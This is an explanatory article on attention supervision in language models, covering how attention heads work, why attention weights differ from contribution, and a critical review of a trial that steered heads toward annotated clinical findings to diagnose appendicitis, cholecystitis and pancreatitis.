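# Steering attention heads toward annotated reasoning cues, and whether attention weight shows how a language model reasons

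## Attention heads, annotated cues and faithful explanations

A language model is given the record of a patient with acute abdominal pain. Annotators have marked the findings in the record that are evidence under clinical guidelines. Training rewards the model for the right diagnosis while steering a few of its attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws from earlier words, toward the marked findings.

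Attention supervision adds a term to the training objective that rewards chosen heads for putting weight on reasoning cues, which are spans of text or reasoning steps that human or machine annotators marked as bearing on the correct answer. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* to train models to tell apart appendicitis, pancreatitis and cholecystitis. Whether this training improves a model's answers is a separate question from whether the weight a head puts on a passage shows what the model used to reach its answer. Accuracy could rise because almost any extra training signal helps, and a model could put weight on every marked finding while its answer depended on something else in the patient's record.

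### What an attention head computes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. GPT-3 has 96 layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, and large models have hundreds or thousands across all their layers. Information passes between tokens only through attention (Barbero, Arroyo and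 colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*), so heads are the natural place to start when studying how a model used its context.

Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value. In the plain terms of *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, the query represents the information a token needs, the key what a token offers, and the value the information it actually provides. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i. Later positions are out of reach, since the model writes from left to right. A function known as softmax then turns these products into shares:

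αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with the sum running over all m ≤ i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The share αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for any one position i add up to exactly 1. The head uses them to average the value vectors, and passes the average through an output matrix W:

yᵢ = W Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

The head then adds yᵢ to a running total at position i, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The layer's other heads and its feed-forward block add their outputs to the same total, and later layers read the sum and add to it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote by adding its negative. The information a head copies can therefore weaken or disappear before the model produces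 an answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points to evidence that parts of the layer other than attention are also essential to mixing information.

### Weight and contribution

The second formula uses both the weights and the value vectors, but a picture of attention usually shows only the weights. To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the text is "fever today", preceded by the special marker that many models place at the start of every input, and a head is gathering information for "today". The scaled query-key products are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the weights.

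| Token | Query-key product | Attention weight | Value vector after the output matrix | Length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 2 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 |
| "fever" | 1 | 0.24 | (4, 3) | 1.22 |
| "today" | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 3) | 0.27 |

The head's output is the sum of the three weighted vectors, (1.05, 1.00). Removing the start marker's vector changes the output only slightly, to (0.98, 1.00), while removing the vector for "fever" reduces it to (0.07, 0.27). The start marker contributes least of the three, but someone who read only the weights would conclude that the head was drawing mainly on it.

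The example follows an argument that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, where they proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. They tested this on BERT, an earlier language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that separate passages, along with commas and periods, had very large weights but contributed little. For the separators, larger weights tended to go with vectors that were shorter before weighting (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Weight is therefore most misleading for separators and punctuation, but vector lengths varied enough among other tokens that equal weights did not mean equal contributions there either.

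Attention sinks are tokens that collect a large share of the attention weight while adding little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks by this mismatch, since a token that matters may also draw a large weight. The sink is most often the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 93% and 99% of the heads in three Llama and Mistral models give the first token an average weight above 0.3. The passages tested were only 64 tokens long, which makes a fixed threshold easier to cross, but the pattern does not depend on small models or short texts. Barbero and colleagues report strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B.

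A common explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes the weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text matches what the head responds to, so the head puts the spare weight on a token whose tiny value vector has little effect on the output. Barbero and colleagues examined one such head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head concentrates its weight on the apostrophe, whose value vector is the longest. Otherwise the weight rests on the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest, and the head does almost nothing. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that the sink's value vector in five open models was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 of the usual length. It also tended to point slightly away from the other value vectors, so the sink still had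 a small effect on the head's output.

Attention sinks, where inactive heads place their weight, have a use. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change disturbed other positions much less when the start marker was present, which fits their view that sinks keep a deep model from blending all its tokens together. Sinks are also avoidable. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a learned gate on each head's output, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, showed no sink. How much a given weight means therefore depends partly on the architecture. Attention supervision moves weight onto a marked finding from other tokens, and if that weight comes from a sink, training has made a previously inactive head active.

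### Mixing across layers

In the first layer, the vector at "fever" comes from that word and its position. Each later layer mixes in information that the heads copy from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) argued in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that this mixing makes raw attention weights unreliable explanations, because a large weight in a late layer falls on a position that no longer represents its word alone. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They found that a token's contribution to its own vector shrinks steadily with depth, though it usually remains the largest single contribution. Weights in later layers therefore still carry some information about individual words, but less clearly than weights in the first layer.

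Sometimes a head attends to a position for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the word there. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, at the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", put a weight of 0.87 on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage described a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer had copied information about Zambia from that name to the position of "a". The later head responded to that information, apparently because this head links places with items that do not belong with them. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, so the effect varied a good deal. Nobody could have guessed its cause from the words the head connected.

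The same problem arises with patient records. An attention head in a late layer that attends to an annotated laboratory result may be reading information about the whole record that earlier heads stored at that position. The laboratory result may also influence the diagnosis through a word that wasn't annotated.

Reading the weights works in some cases. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with attention but no feed-forward blocks, and found that heads acting in isolation are straightforward to interpret but become harder to interpret when one builds on another. Their main example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Its weights show quite accurately which token it copies, but not that it depends on a head in the layer below, which records at each position what the previous token was. Anyone who judged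 that earlier head by its weights would think it trivial, because they show only that it looks back one token. Abnar and Zuidema tried to address this problem by combining weights across layers. Both of their methods agreed better than raw weights did with importance scores from gradients and from ablation (removing something to see what changes).

Even within one head, attention weights can differ in ways that don't affect the output. If two tokens have identical value vectors, for example, shifting weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved more broadly that when a text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights generally yield the same output. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, and a patient record can easily have more tokens than that.

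### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people, and faithful if it matches what actually produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stressed the distinction because researchers often conflated the two. One of their examples is a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, that writes explanations for a model's decisions. Its explanations may be convincing, but they may not describe the model's computation. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a diagnostic model predicts appendicitis when a record begins with a certain header, because that header is used on a ward where most patients have appendicitis. An explanation that pointed to the header would be faithful, but surgeons would not accept it as a reason to operate.

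The first kind of failure is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the model's reasons, and believes the account.

Their guidelines for testing faithfulness exclude human judgements of how good an explanation is, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also exclude human labels of the right answer or the right evidence, because such labels reflect what people think the model should do. The marks in a patient record are labels of this kind. When a head's weight lines up with them, the match is evidence of plausibility, but faithfulness needs a separate test. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, start from the same idea of faithfulness but define it in practice as attention that puts most of its weight on the words a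 human reader would judge relevant to the task. That definition would wrongly count the header explanation as unfaithful, even though the model used the header.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs. Experiments that alter or replace attention weights to see whether the output changes are best read as evidence about the degree of faithfulness.

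### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the added loss

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A loss function measures the model's error as a number, and training changes the model's parameters (the numbers in its matrices) in small steps that lower the loss.

Training every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing power and memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. Training changes only the thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and 16.8 million entries, thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have about 66,000 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. Li and colleagues used LoRA for their diagnostic models and report that it updates less than 1% of the parameters.

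An auxiliary loss is a second measure of error that training lowers along with the first:

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The factor λ sets how much the second term counts. Tutek and Šnajder, for example, trained text classifiers to also predict masked words, which made up 15% of the tokens, and adjusted λ so that this prediction task would not dominate. They wanted to keep the vector at each position closer to its own word, so that a weight on the position would be more informative about that word.

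In attention supervision, the auxiliary loss falls when the selected heads put more weight on the marked cues. This loss depends on the attention weights α, and therefore on the queries and keys, but it does not include the value vectors of those heads. A head can minimize it while copying almost nothing from the marked cues, as with the start marker in the example above. Only the task loss rewards copying useful information.

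## A trial in medical diagnosis

Li and colleagues chose appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis, which are inflammations of the appendix, gallbladder and pancreas, because all three can begin with sudden abdominal pain and doctors sometimes mistake one for another. Other researchers had improved medical models with better prompts or more medical text. Li and colleagues thought these methods could make answers more accurate without guaranteeing anything about how a model used the evidence. They wanted to train that use directly by supervising the model's attention.

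The trial used two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Qwen) is a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek-distill) has the same architecture but was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model built for step-by-step reasoning.

### Marking the findings

The researchers used published guidelines to list relevant findings from physical examinations, laboratory tests and radiology reports. The list includes tenderness in the lower right abdomen, a high level of the pancreatic enzyme lipase, and a thickened gallbladder wall on a scan. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then checked each patient record against the list. For each item, it output "no", or "yes" followed by the original wording in the record. The researchers reviewed and corrected the results by hand.

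The annotation prompt did not include the patient's diagnosis, so the larger model could not tailor its marks to the right answer. The prompt's sample answer mistakenly pairs "right upper quadrant" with RLQ, the abbreviation for the right lower quadrant. Tenderness in the upper right suggests a problem with the gallbladder, and tenderness in the lower right suggests one with the appendix, so the manual review had to catch this kind of confusion.

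The researchers then put a pair of tags around each marked finding in the record, using a different pair for each of the three headings. The tags matter a good deal because they give the model information about where the evidence is, even before any attention loss is applied.

### Choosing the heads

To find heads worth training, Li and colleagues gave each model a patient record with the correct diagnosis and asked which findings supported it. As the model wrote its explanation, they recorded which token in the record each head weighted most, and gave the head a point whenever that token was inside a marked finding. They divided the points by the number of marked tokens to get the head score, which they call the Etiology-Aware Score. They calculated it separately for physical findings, laboratory results and radiology.

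Suppose the marked laboratory findings cover 8 tokens and the explanation is 20 tokens long. If a head's largest weight falls on one of those 8 tokens at 6 of the 20 steps, its laboratory score is 6/8, or 0.75. A head that at every step puts 0.40 of its weight on the start marker and 0.20 on each of three laboratory tokens scores zero, because its largest single weight is always on the marker, even though 60% of its weight is on the findings. Most heads in many models use the first token as an attention sink, so the score probably misses some heads that also attend to the findings. Dividing by the number of marked tokens doesn't change how heads rank under one heading, because the divisor is the same for every head.

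The researchers scored the heads on 120 records for each disease and 40 mixed ones. They compared the ten best heads for different diseases using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Two lists of ten with nine heads in common have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82. Most of Qwen's values were above 0.8, so its lists were nearly identical from one disease to the next. DeepSeek-distill's lists for laboratory tests and radiology overlapped much less. Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's consistency as a stable sensitivity to diagnostic evidence in general. Qwen's lists would also be consistent if these heads simply locate whatever passage the model is about to restate, because listing supporting findings involves a lot of restating.

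They chose four of the 784 heads in each model, which has 28 layers of 28 heads. In Qwen, head 15 in layer 19 and head 25 in layer 21 covered physical findings and laboratory tests, while head 5 in layer 21 and head 7 in layer 22 covered radiology. In DeepSeek-distill, head 22 in layer 19 and head 5 in layer 21 covered physical findings and laboratory tests, while head 8 in layer 3 and head 5 in layer 27 covered radiology.

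All four heads were selected while the model was justifying a diagnosis it already had. Working out an unknown diagnosis is a different task and may depend on different heads. The score used to select them also contains no information about whether a head affects the answer, unlike scores based on switching a head off.

### The loss

During fine-tuning, the attention loss depends on how much of a head's total weight falls on the marked findings. Li and colleagues define this share for a finding that runs from token i to token j in a text of n tokens:

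Att = Σ_y Σ_x∈[i, j] A(x, y) / Σ_y Σ_x A(x, y)

Here A is the table of the head's attention weights, and the sums without limits run over the whole text. For the formula to work, x must be the token that receives the weight and y the position that gathers information. A made-up text of four tokens, with "lipase" and "high" as the marked finding, shows why.

| Position gathering information | Weight on start marker | Weight on "lipase" | Weight on "high" | Weight on "diagnosis" | Total on marked tokens |
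|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "lipase" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "high" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "diagnosis" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to 1.1 and all the weights add up to 4, so the share is 1.1/4, or 0.275. If x stood for the gathering position instead, the numerator would be the sum of the rows for "lipase" and "high". Each row always adds up to 1, so the share would be 2/4 and training could not change it.

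Under the workable reading, the share is an average over every position in the text, so the position where the model produces its diagnosis counts no more than any other. Suppose training moved all the weight in the rows for "lipase" and "high" onto the marked tokens and left the row for "diagnosis" unchanged. The share would double to 0.55, although the head would attend no more to the finding at the position that produces the answer. The share also has a ceiling, because tokens before a finding cannot attend to it. In this example the start marker's row stays at zero, so the share can never exceed 0.75. A finding near the end of a long record has a much lower ceiling than one near the beginning.

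If the researchers number layers from zero, as programmers usually do, head 5 in layer 27 of DeepSeek-distill is in the last layer. The output of a last-layer head at one position affects only the prediction of the next token, because no later layer can carry it to other positions. Most of the attention weight that the loss rewards in this head is at positions inside the patient record, so if this is the last layer, that weight cannot directly influence the diagnosis.

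The full objective combines the share with an ordinary loss for the diagnosis:

total loss = diagnosis loss + (λ/2) × (1 + cos(πe/E)) × (1 − average Att)

The average is over the chosen heads, e is the current training step, and E is the total number of steps. The diagnosis loss uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer slightly below 1 and divides the remainder among the wrong answers. This keeps training from pushing the model toward complete certainty. With three diseases and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the targets are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the model gives the right disease a probability of 0.80 and the others 0.15 and 0.05, the diagnosis loss is about 0.45.

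If λ = 1 and the average share is 0.275, the last bracket equals 0.725. At the first step the cosine is 1, so the attention term contributes its full 0.725 and the total is about 1.17. The term's contribution falls to 0.36 halfway through training, 0.11 after three quarters, and zero at the last step. Li and colleagues chose this schedule so that the model would not overfit to particular passages. It also means that toward the end the attention term barely constrains the attention weights, and the diagnosis loss can shift them.

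### Patients in Boston and Hangzhou

The main test used 2,143 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis and 538 pancreatitis. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) drew a dataset from the same database with exactly the same counts for these three diseases, plus 257 cases of diverticulitis. Li and colleagues partly followed that paper's procedure for preparing the records.

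To avoid giving the answer away, Hager and colleagues kept only the "findings" part of each radiology report, because radiologists often name the disease in their conclusions, and blanked out any remaining mention of the primary diagnosis. Even so, the radiology reports for 791 of the 957 appendicitis patients (82.7%) plainly described an appendix that was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. Nearly every model therefore found appendicitis easy to diagnose, and most of the room for improvement was in the other two diseases.

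The researchers used five-fold cross-validation: they split the patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. With attention supervision, Qwen reached an accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 91.6% for plain LoRA fine-tuning on records without tags. DeepSeek-distill reached 90.9%, compared with 82.2%. Without any fine-tuning, DeepSeek-distill recognised only 42.9% of the cholecystitis cases.

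The main result is an average gain of 15.65% over "baseline models". If that means percentage points over the two models before fine-tuning, those models initially averaged about 77.5%, and plain LoRA accounts for more than half of the gain. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times their size, recognised 97.9% of appendicitis, 86% of cholecystitis and 83.4% of pancreatitis cases without fine-tuning. Its average, weighted by number of patients, is about 90.7%, roughly level with DeepSeek-distill after attention supervision.

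Hager and colleagues asked four hospital doctors to diagnose 80 patients from their dataset. The residents in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. Qwen's 95.4% does not show that it diagnoses better than they do, because the doctors' patients included cases of diverticulitis and the doctors had not first studied some 1,700 records from the same hospital with the diagnoses attached.

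The second group of patients was much harder to diagnose. It consisted of 263 people who had visited a hospital of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, between 2010 and 2021, and whose first diagnosis there differed from the final one. For example, a patient with cholecystitis might first have been diagnosed with gallstones. There were 103 cases of appendicitis, 54 of cholecystitis and 106 of pancreatitis. The records were in Chinese, while the marked findings used in training were in English. The records were also sparse. Abdominal pain appears in 24% of them, compared with 97% of the Boston records, and each imaging finding appears in fewer than 5%, so the heads trained on radiology had almost nothing to attend to.

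| Model | No fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | Attention supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70.1% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-distill | 31.6% | 25.8% | 41.1% |

Plain LoRA made both models worse on these patients, which is common when test data differ a lot from training data. Attention supervision avoided this drop. Qwen scored only 0.2 points higher than it did without fine-tuning, a difference of less than one patient. DeepSeek-distill improved more, with about 25 more patients diagnosed correctly than without fine-tuning. But 106 of the 263 patients had pancreatitis, so a program that gave everyone this diagnosis would score 40.3%. DeepSeek-distill scored 41.1%, so it was still close to useless here.

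For this comparison, Li and colleagues used the best-performing of the five folds for each method, so there is only one trained model per method and no measure of how much the result would vary between training runs.

### Separating the tags from the attention loss

Attention supervision differs from plain LoRA in both the tags and the attention loss, so Li and colleagues also ran ablations to separate their effects. They trained one variant on tagged records without the attention loss. In another, they applied the loss to every head instead of selecting heads by score. The figures for the three diseases are recall, the percentage of patients with the disease whom the model diagnosed correctly.

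| Model | Training | Accuracy | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | no tags, no attention loss | 91.56 | 99.06 | 85.21 | 85.75 |
| Qwen | tags only | 94.15 | 99.48 | 94.00 | 84.31 |
| Qwen | tags, loss on four heads | 95.42 | 98.33 | 90.11 | 96.65 |
| Qwen | tags, loss on all heads | 73.89 | 94.27 | 30.77 | 89.72 |
| DeepSeek-distill | no tags, no attention loss | 82.21 | 98.47 | 80.96 | 54.66 |
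| DeepSeek-distill | tags only | 90.21 | 98.96 | 94.62 | 69.15 |
| DeepSeek-distill | tags, loss on four heads | 90.94 | 98.85 | 84.77 | 84.20 |
| DeepSeek-distill | tags, loss on all heads | 74.15 | 96.07 | 74.14 | 30.34 |

Most of the gain over plain LoRA comes from the tags, which account for 2.6 of Qwen's 3.9 points and 8.0 of DeepSeek-distill's 8.7. The attention loss adds 1.3 points for Qwen and 0.7 for DeepSeek-distill, or about 27 and 16 patients out of 2,143.

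These small totals combine larger gains and losses on individual diseases. In DeepSeek-distill, the loss led to about 81 more correct diagnoses of pancreatitis and 64 fewer of cholecystitis. In Qwen, it led to about 66 more for pancreatitis, 25 fewer for cholecystitis and 11 fewer for appendicitis. Pancreatitis had the fewest training cases, and Li and colleagues suggest that the loss keeps the model balanced by directing it to the finer distinctions between diseases. That is plausible for Qwen, where the gains clearly outweigh the losses. DeepSeek-distill's result looks more like a shift in which disease the model predicts in uncertain cases. A standard way to produce such a shift without attention supervision is to give errors on the rarest disease more weight in the diagnosis loss. A comparison with that simpler method would have been useful.

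Li and colleagues do not state clearly in either version of their paper whether the test records also had tags, which affects how to interpret the tags' effect. They write that the tags help the model distinguish types of evidence "without introducing explicit task-specific labels at inference time". This could mean that the test records had no tags, or only that the tags do not reveal the diagnosis.

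If the test records were tagged, then a model more than four times larger, with human reviewers behind it, had found the relevant passages before the small model began. A hospital would have to have each new patient's record tagged in the same way. Other results from the same data suggest that this kind of help can be substantial. Hager and colleagues found that older models generally did better when all normal laboratory results were removed from the record. Giving Llama 2 Chat only the patient's history and the radiology report, instead of all the evidence, raised its accuracy on cholecystitis by 18.5 points. These models had no extra training, and they improved because the input contained less irrelevant material. If the test records had no tags, the result would be more impressive, since the models would have learned from tagged examples to find the evidence unaided. An improvement of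 8 points from tags alone is easier to explain if the tags were present at test time.

When the loss applied to all heads, accuracy fell to about 74% in both models, well below plain LoRA, and Qwen missed more than two thirds of the cholecystitis cases. Li and colleagues conclude that forcing attention in the wrong places disturbs the model. But the drop is weak evidence for the head score, because this variant trained 784 heads where the main method trained four. Many heads serve other functions, such as tracking the previous token, and many are idle, with their weight on an attention sink. Pushing them all onto the findings would probably do harm even if the four chosen heads were nothing special. The researchers also had to match heads to findings, which they did by layer: the first quarter of the layers got physical findings, the middle half radiology and the last quarter laboratory results.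 Training four randomly chosen heads would have been a fairer comparison.

The trial also lacks a random-target control, in which the same four heads learn to attend to randomly chosen tokens. Without this control, it is unclear whether the accuracy gain of about one point depends on the clinical content of the marks.

### The statistics

Li and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant, with P = 0.0312 in 14 of 16 comparisons. This value recurs because it is the smallest that the test they used, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can give with five folds. The test uses the signs and size ranks of the five differences between two methods, one from each fold. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The five signs would then have 32 equally likely combinations, and only one of them has every fold favouring the new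 method, which gives a P value of 1/32, or 0.03125.

GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives 0.062 as the lowest P value that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can return with five pairs when it is two-sided, meaning that it allows for a difference in either direction. This is twice the one-sided minimum. Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test* also lists no significant result at the 5% level for a two-sided test with five pairs. Li and colleagues could get below 0.05 only because they used the one-sided form. Their P value means that the new method won in all five folds, and it would be the same whether each win was by a tenth of a point or by 20 points.

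The two exceptions are the comparisons with plain LoRA on appendicitis. For DeepSeek-distill, P was 0.0625, which is the result when only the smallest of the five differences favors plain LoRA. For Qwen, P was 0.8438 because plain LoRA did slightly better. Sixteen comparisons would normally call for a stricter threshold, which this test cannot meet because its smallest possible P value is 0.031. The five folds are also not fully independent, since any two training sets share three quarters of their patients.

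The larger gains are still credible. An improvement of almost 9 points over plain LoRA across more than 2,000 patients, with a win in every fold, is unlikely to be luck. The contribution of the attention loss is less certain, because none of the 16 tests compares the full method with tags alone. The recall figures allow a rough check. For DeepSeek-distill, adding the loss changed the diagnoses of at least 146 patients from wrong to right or the reverse, for a net gain of 16 correct diagnoses. If each change were equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a net difference that large about one time in five. For Qwen, at least 102 patients' diagnoses changed and the net gain was 27 to 30, which chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The true number of changes may be higher, which would weaken both results. The loss probably improved Qwen a little, but it may have had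 no effect on DeepSeek-distill's overall accuracy.

Li and colleagues also report two different accuracies for DeepSeek-distill on pancreatitis after attention supervision, 73.3% in the text and 84.20% in the ablation table. The table is almost certainly right, because its figure fits both the overall accuracy of 90.94% and the stated gain of 29.5 points over plain LoRA. An accuracy of 73.3% on pancreatitis would lower the overall accuracy to about 88%.

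The paper's text reports that Qwen gained 15.7 points over plain LoRA on cholecystitis and 23.3 on pancreatitis, but the table implies gains of 4.9 and 10.9. Subtracting the reported gains from Qwen's final results gives starting points of 74.4% and 73.3%. These may be Qwen's scores before any fine-tuning, and the stray 73.3% may have come from the same place. For DeepSeek-distill with the loss on all heads, the recall figures imply an accuracy of 72.9%, about a point below the published one. These slips do not change the overall picture, but the text makes Qwen's gain from attention supervision look two or three times as large as it was.

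### The focus score

Besides testing accuracy, the researchers wanted to see whether the models reasoned better. They introduced a focus score, which measures how much attention a model gives the marked findings while making a diagnosis. Of the three versions of Qwen, the one with attention supervision had the highest focus score on all three diseases. The same was true of DeepSeek-distill.

The training had rewarded the heads for attending to the findings, so a higher score confirms that the training worked as intended. It is not independent evidence of better reasoning, because the score would also rise if the heads attended to the findings but copied nothing useful from them. The attention loss does not prevent this.

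The trial's results suggest that a model can become more accurate while paying less attention to the findings that experts consider relevant. Plain LoRA lowered DeepSeek-distill's focus score on every disease, which Li and colleagues call unexpected. Yet the same training nearly doubled its accuracy on cholecystitis, from 42.9% to 81%.

The Hangzhou records offer an opposite case, in which Qwen's attention moved toward what a doctor would look at but its accuracy barely changed. The researchers collected the ten tokens that received the most attention in each record, filtered out passages they considered trivial, and counted how often the tokens fell on each remaining type of passage. The instruction "You are a doctor" ranked near the top for every model. Otherwise, the models without attention supervision tended to attend to general terms such as "Complete blood count", while the supervised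 ones attended more to specific findings such as "Right lower abdominal pain" and "Increased absolute neutrophil count". Training had used English findings, so the shift in attention carried over to another language, and the models had learned more than a habit of attending to particular English words. But Qwen's accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 70.1% before any fine-tuning.

The researchers also compared the models' explanations with reference texts using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. This measure is less circular because the attention loss does not reward it directly. DeepSeek-distill improved on all three diseases. Qwen improved on cholecystitis and pancreatitis but fell slightly below its original level on appendicitis. However, a closer match with a reference text only makes an explanation more plausible.

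Li and colleagues seem to have recognised part of the problem, because they toned down their claims when they revised the paper. They renamed the list of findings from "clinical reasoning scaffolding" to Clinical Etiology Schema, the loss from "reasoning-guided" to "structure-guided", and the measure of attention from Reasoning Focus Score to Inference Focus Score. In the first version they wrote that the model "internalizes clinically credible reasoning patterns", and suggested that one of DeepSeek-distill's heads might have a core role in the whole chain of diagnostic reasoning. They now say that the chosen heads' attention aligns with the marked evidence, deny that this gives the heads a causal role in the diagnosis, and advise caution in interpreting the focus score.

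The narrower claim, that the score only describes where attention goes, is easier to defend. Such a score can reasonably be used to check that training moved attention to the intended places. But the paper still claims more "inspectable evidence utilization" in its revised abstract and trustworthy decisions in its title. Inspecting the attention weight on a lipase result doesn't show whether the model used the result. Testing that would require removing the result from the record, or blocking the heads that attend to it, and seeing whether the diagnosis changed. The trial included no such experiment.

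## Fine-tuning trials on other tasks

In the diagnosis trial, the attention loss added about one point of accuracy, and no control showed whether the clinical content of the marks mattered. Researchers have tried attention supervision on several other tasks, sometimes with better controls. The trials differ in where the target attention comes from, which heads they train, how the loss measures the gap between actual and target attention, and how heavily they weight that loss.

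### Targets, heads and weights

The older trials used human annotations as the target for attention. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) used words that annotators had marked as expressing a sentiment. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used words from explanations that people had written or highlighted.

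Human marks are expensive, so some researchers take the target attention from a model instead. Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention*, trained a small model to copy the attention of a larger one. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, took the target from a frozen copy of the same model whose input also included the worked solution. They dropped any weight the copy put on the solution, which is not in the trained model's input, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, uses both sources. Training starts with human marks and then switches to the tokens that an explanation method ranks highest.

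The target for training attention can also come from knowledge of how a model works. Some heads copy labels from worked examples in a prompt. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such heads to attend to the right label.

| Task | Target | Heads trained | Loss | Weight of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | words people marked | one attention layer in an older type of network | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.3 |
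| Language inference | words from people's explanations | 3 of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer | squared error | 1.0 |
| Classification from examples | the correct label in the prompt | heads that already attend mainly to labels | attention mass | no other loss |
| School mathematics and common sense | a larger model's attention to numbers or keywords | all layers, weighted | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1.0 |
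| Competition mathematics | attention of the same model when shown the solution | average of all heads in the last layer | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.5 |

The numbers in the last column are not comparable between rows because the losses have different scales. Within one design, the weight can be too high. Arib and colleagues tried four weights on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 33.8% at 0.25 and 34.0% at 0.5, but fell to 31.8% at 2.0, where matching the attention target began to compete with learning the task.

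### Three ways to measure the gap

Let aᵢ be the weight a head gives token i, and dᵢ the target weight. When the target comes from marks, each marked token usually gets an equal share of the total of 1, and every other token gets 0. The three common measures are:

squared error = Σᵢ (aᵢ − dᵢ)²

Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σᵢ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / aᵢ), where tokens with dᵢ = 0 add nothing

attention mass = Σ aᵢ over the marked tokens

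Training lowers the squared error or the divergence, but raises the attention mass. For example, training with the diagnosis loss raises the mass by lowering 1 − mass.

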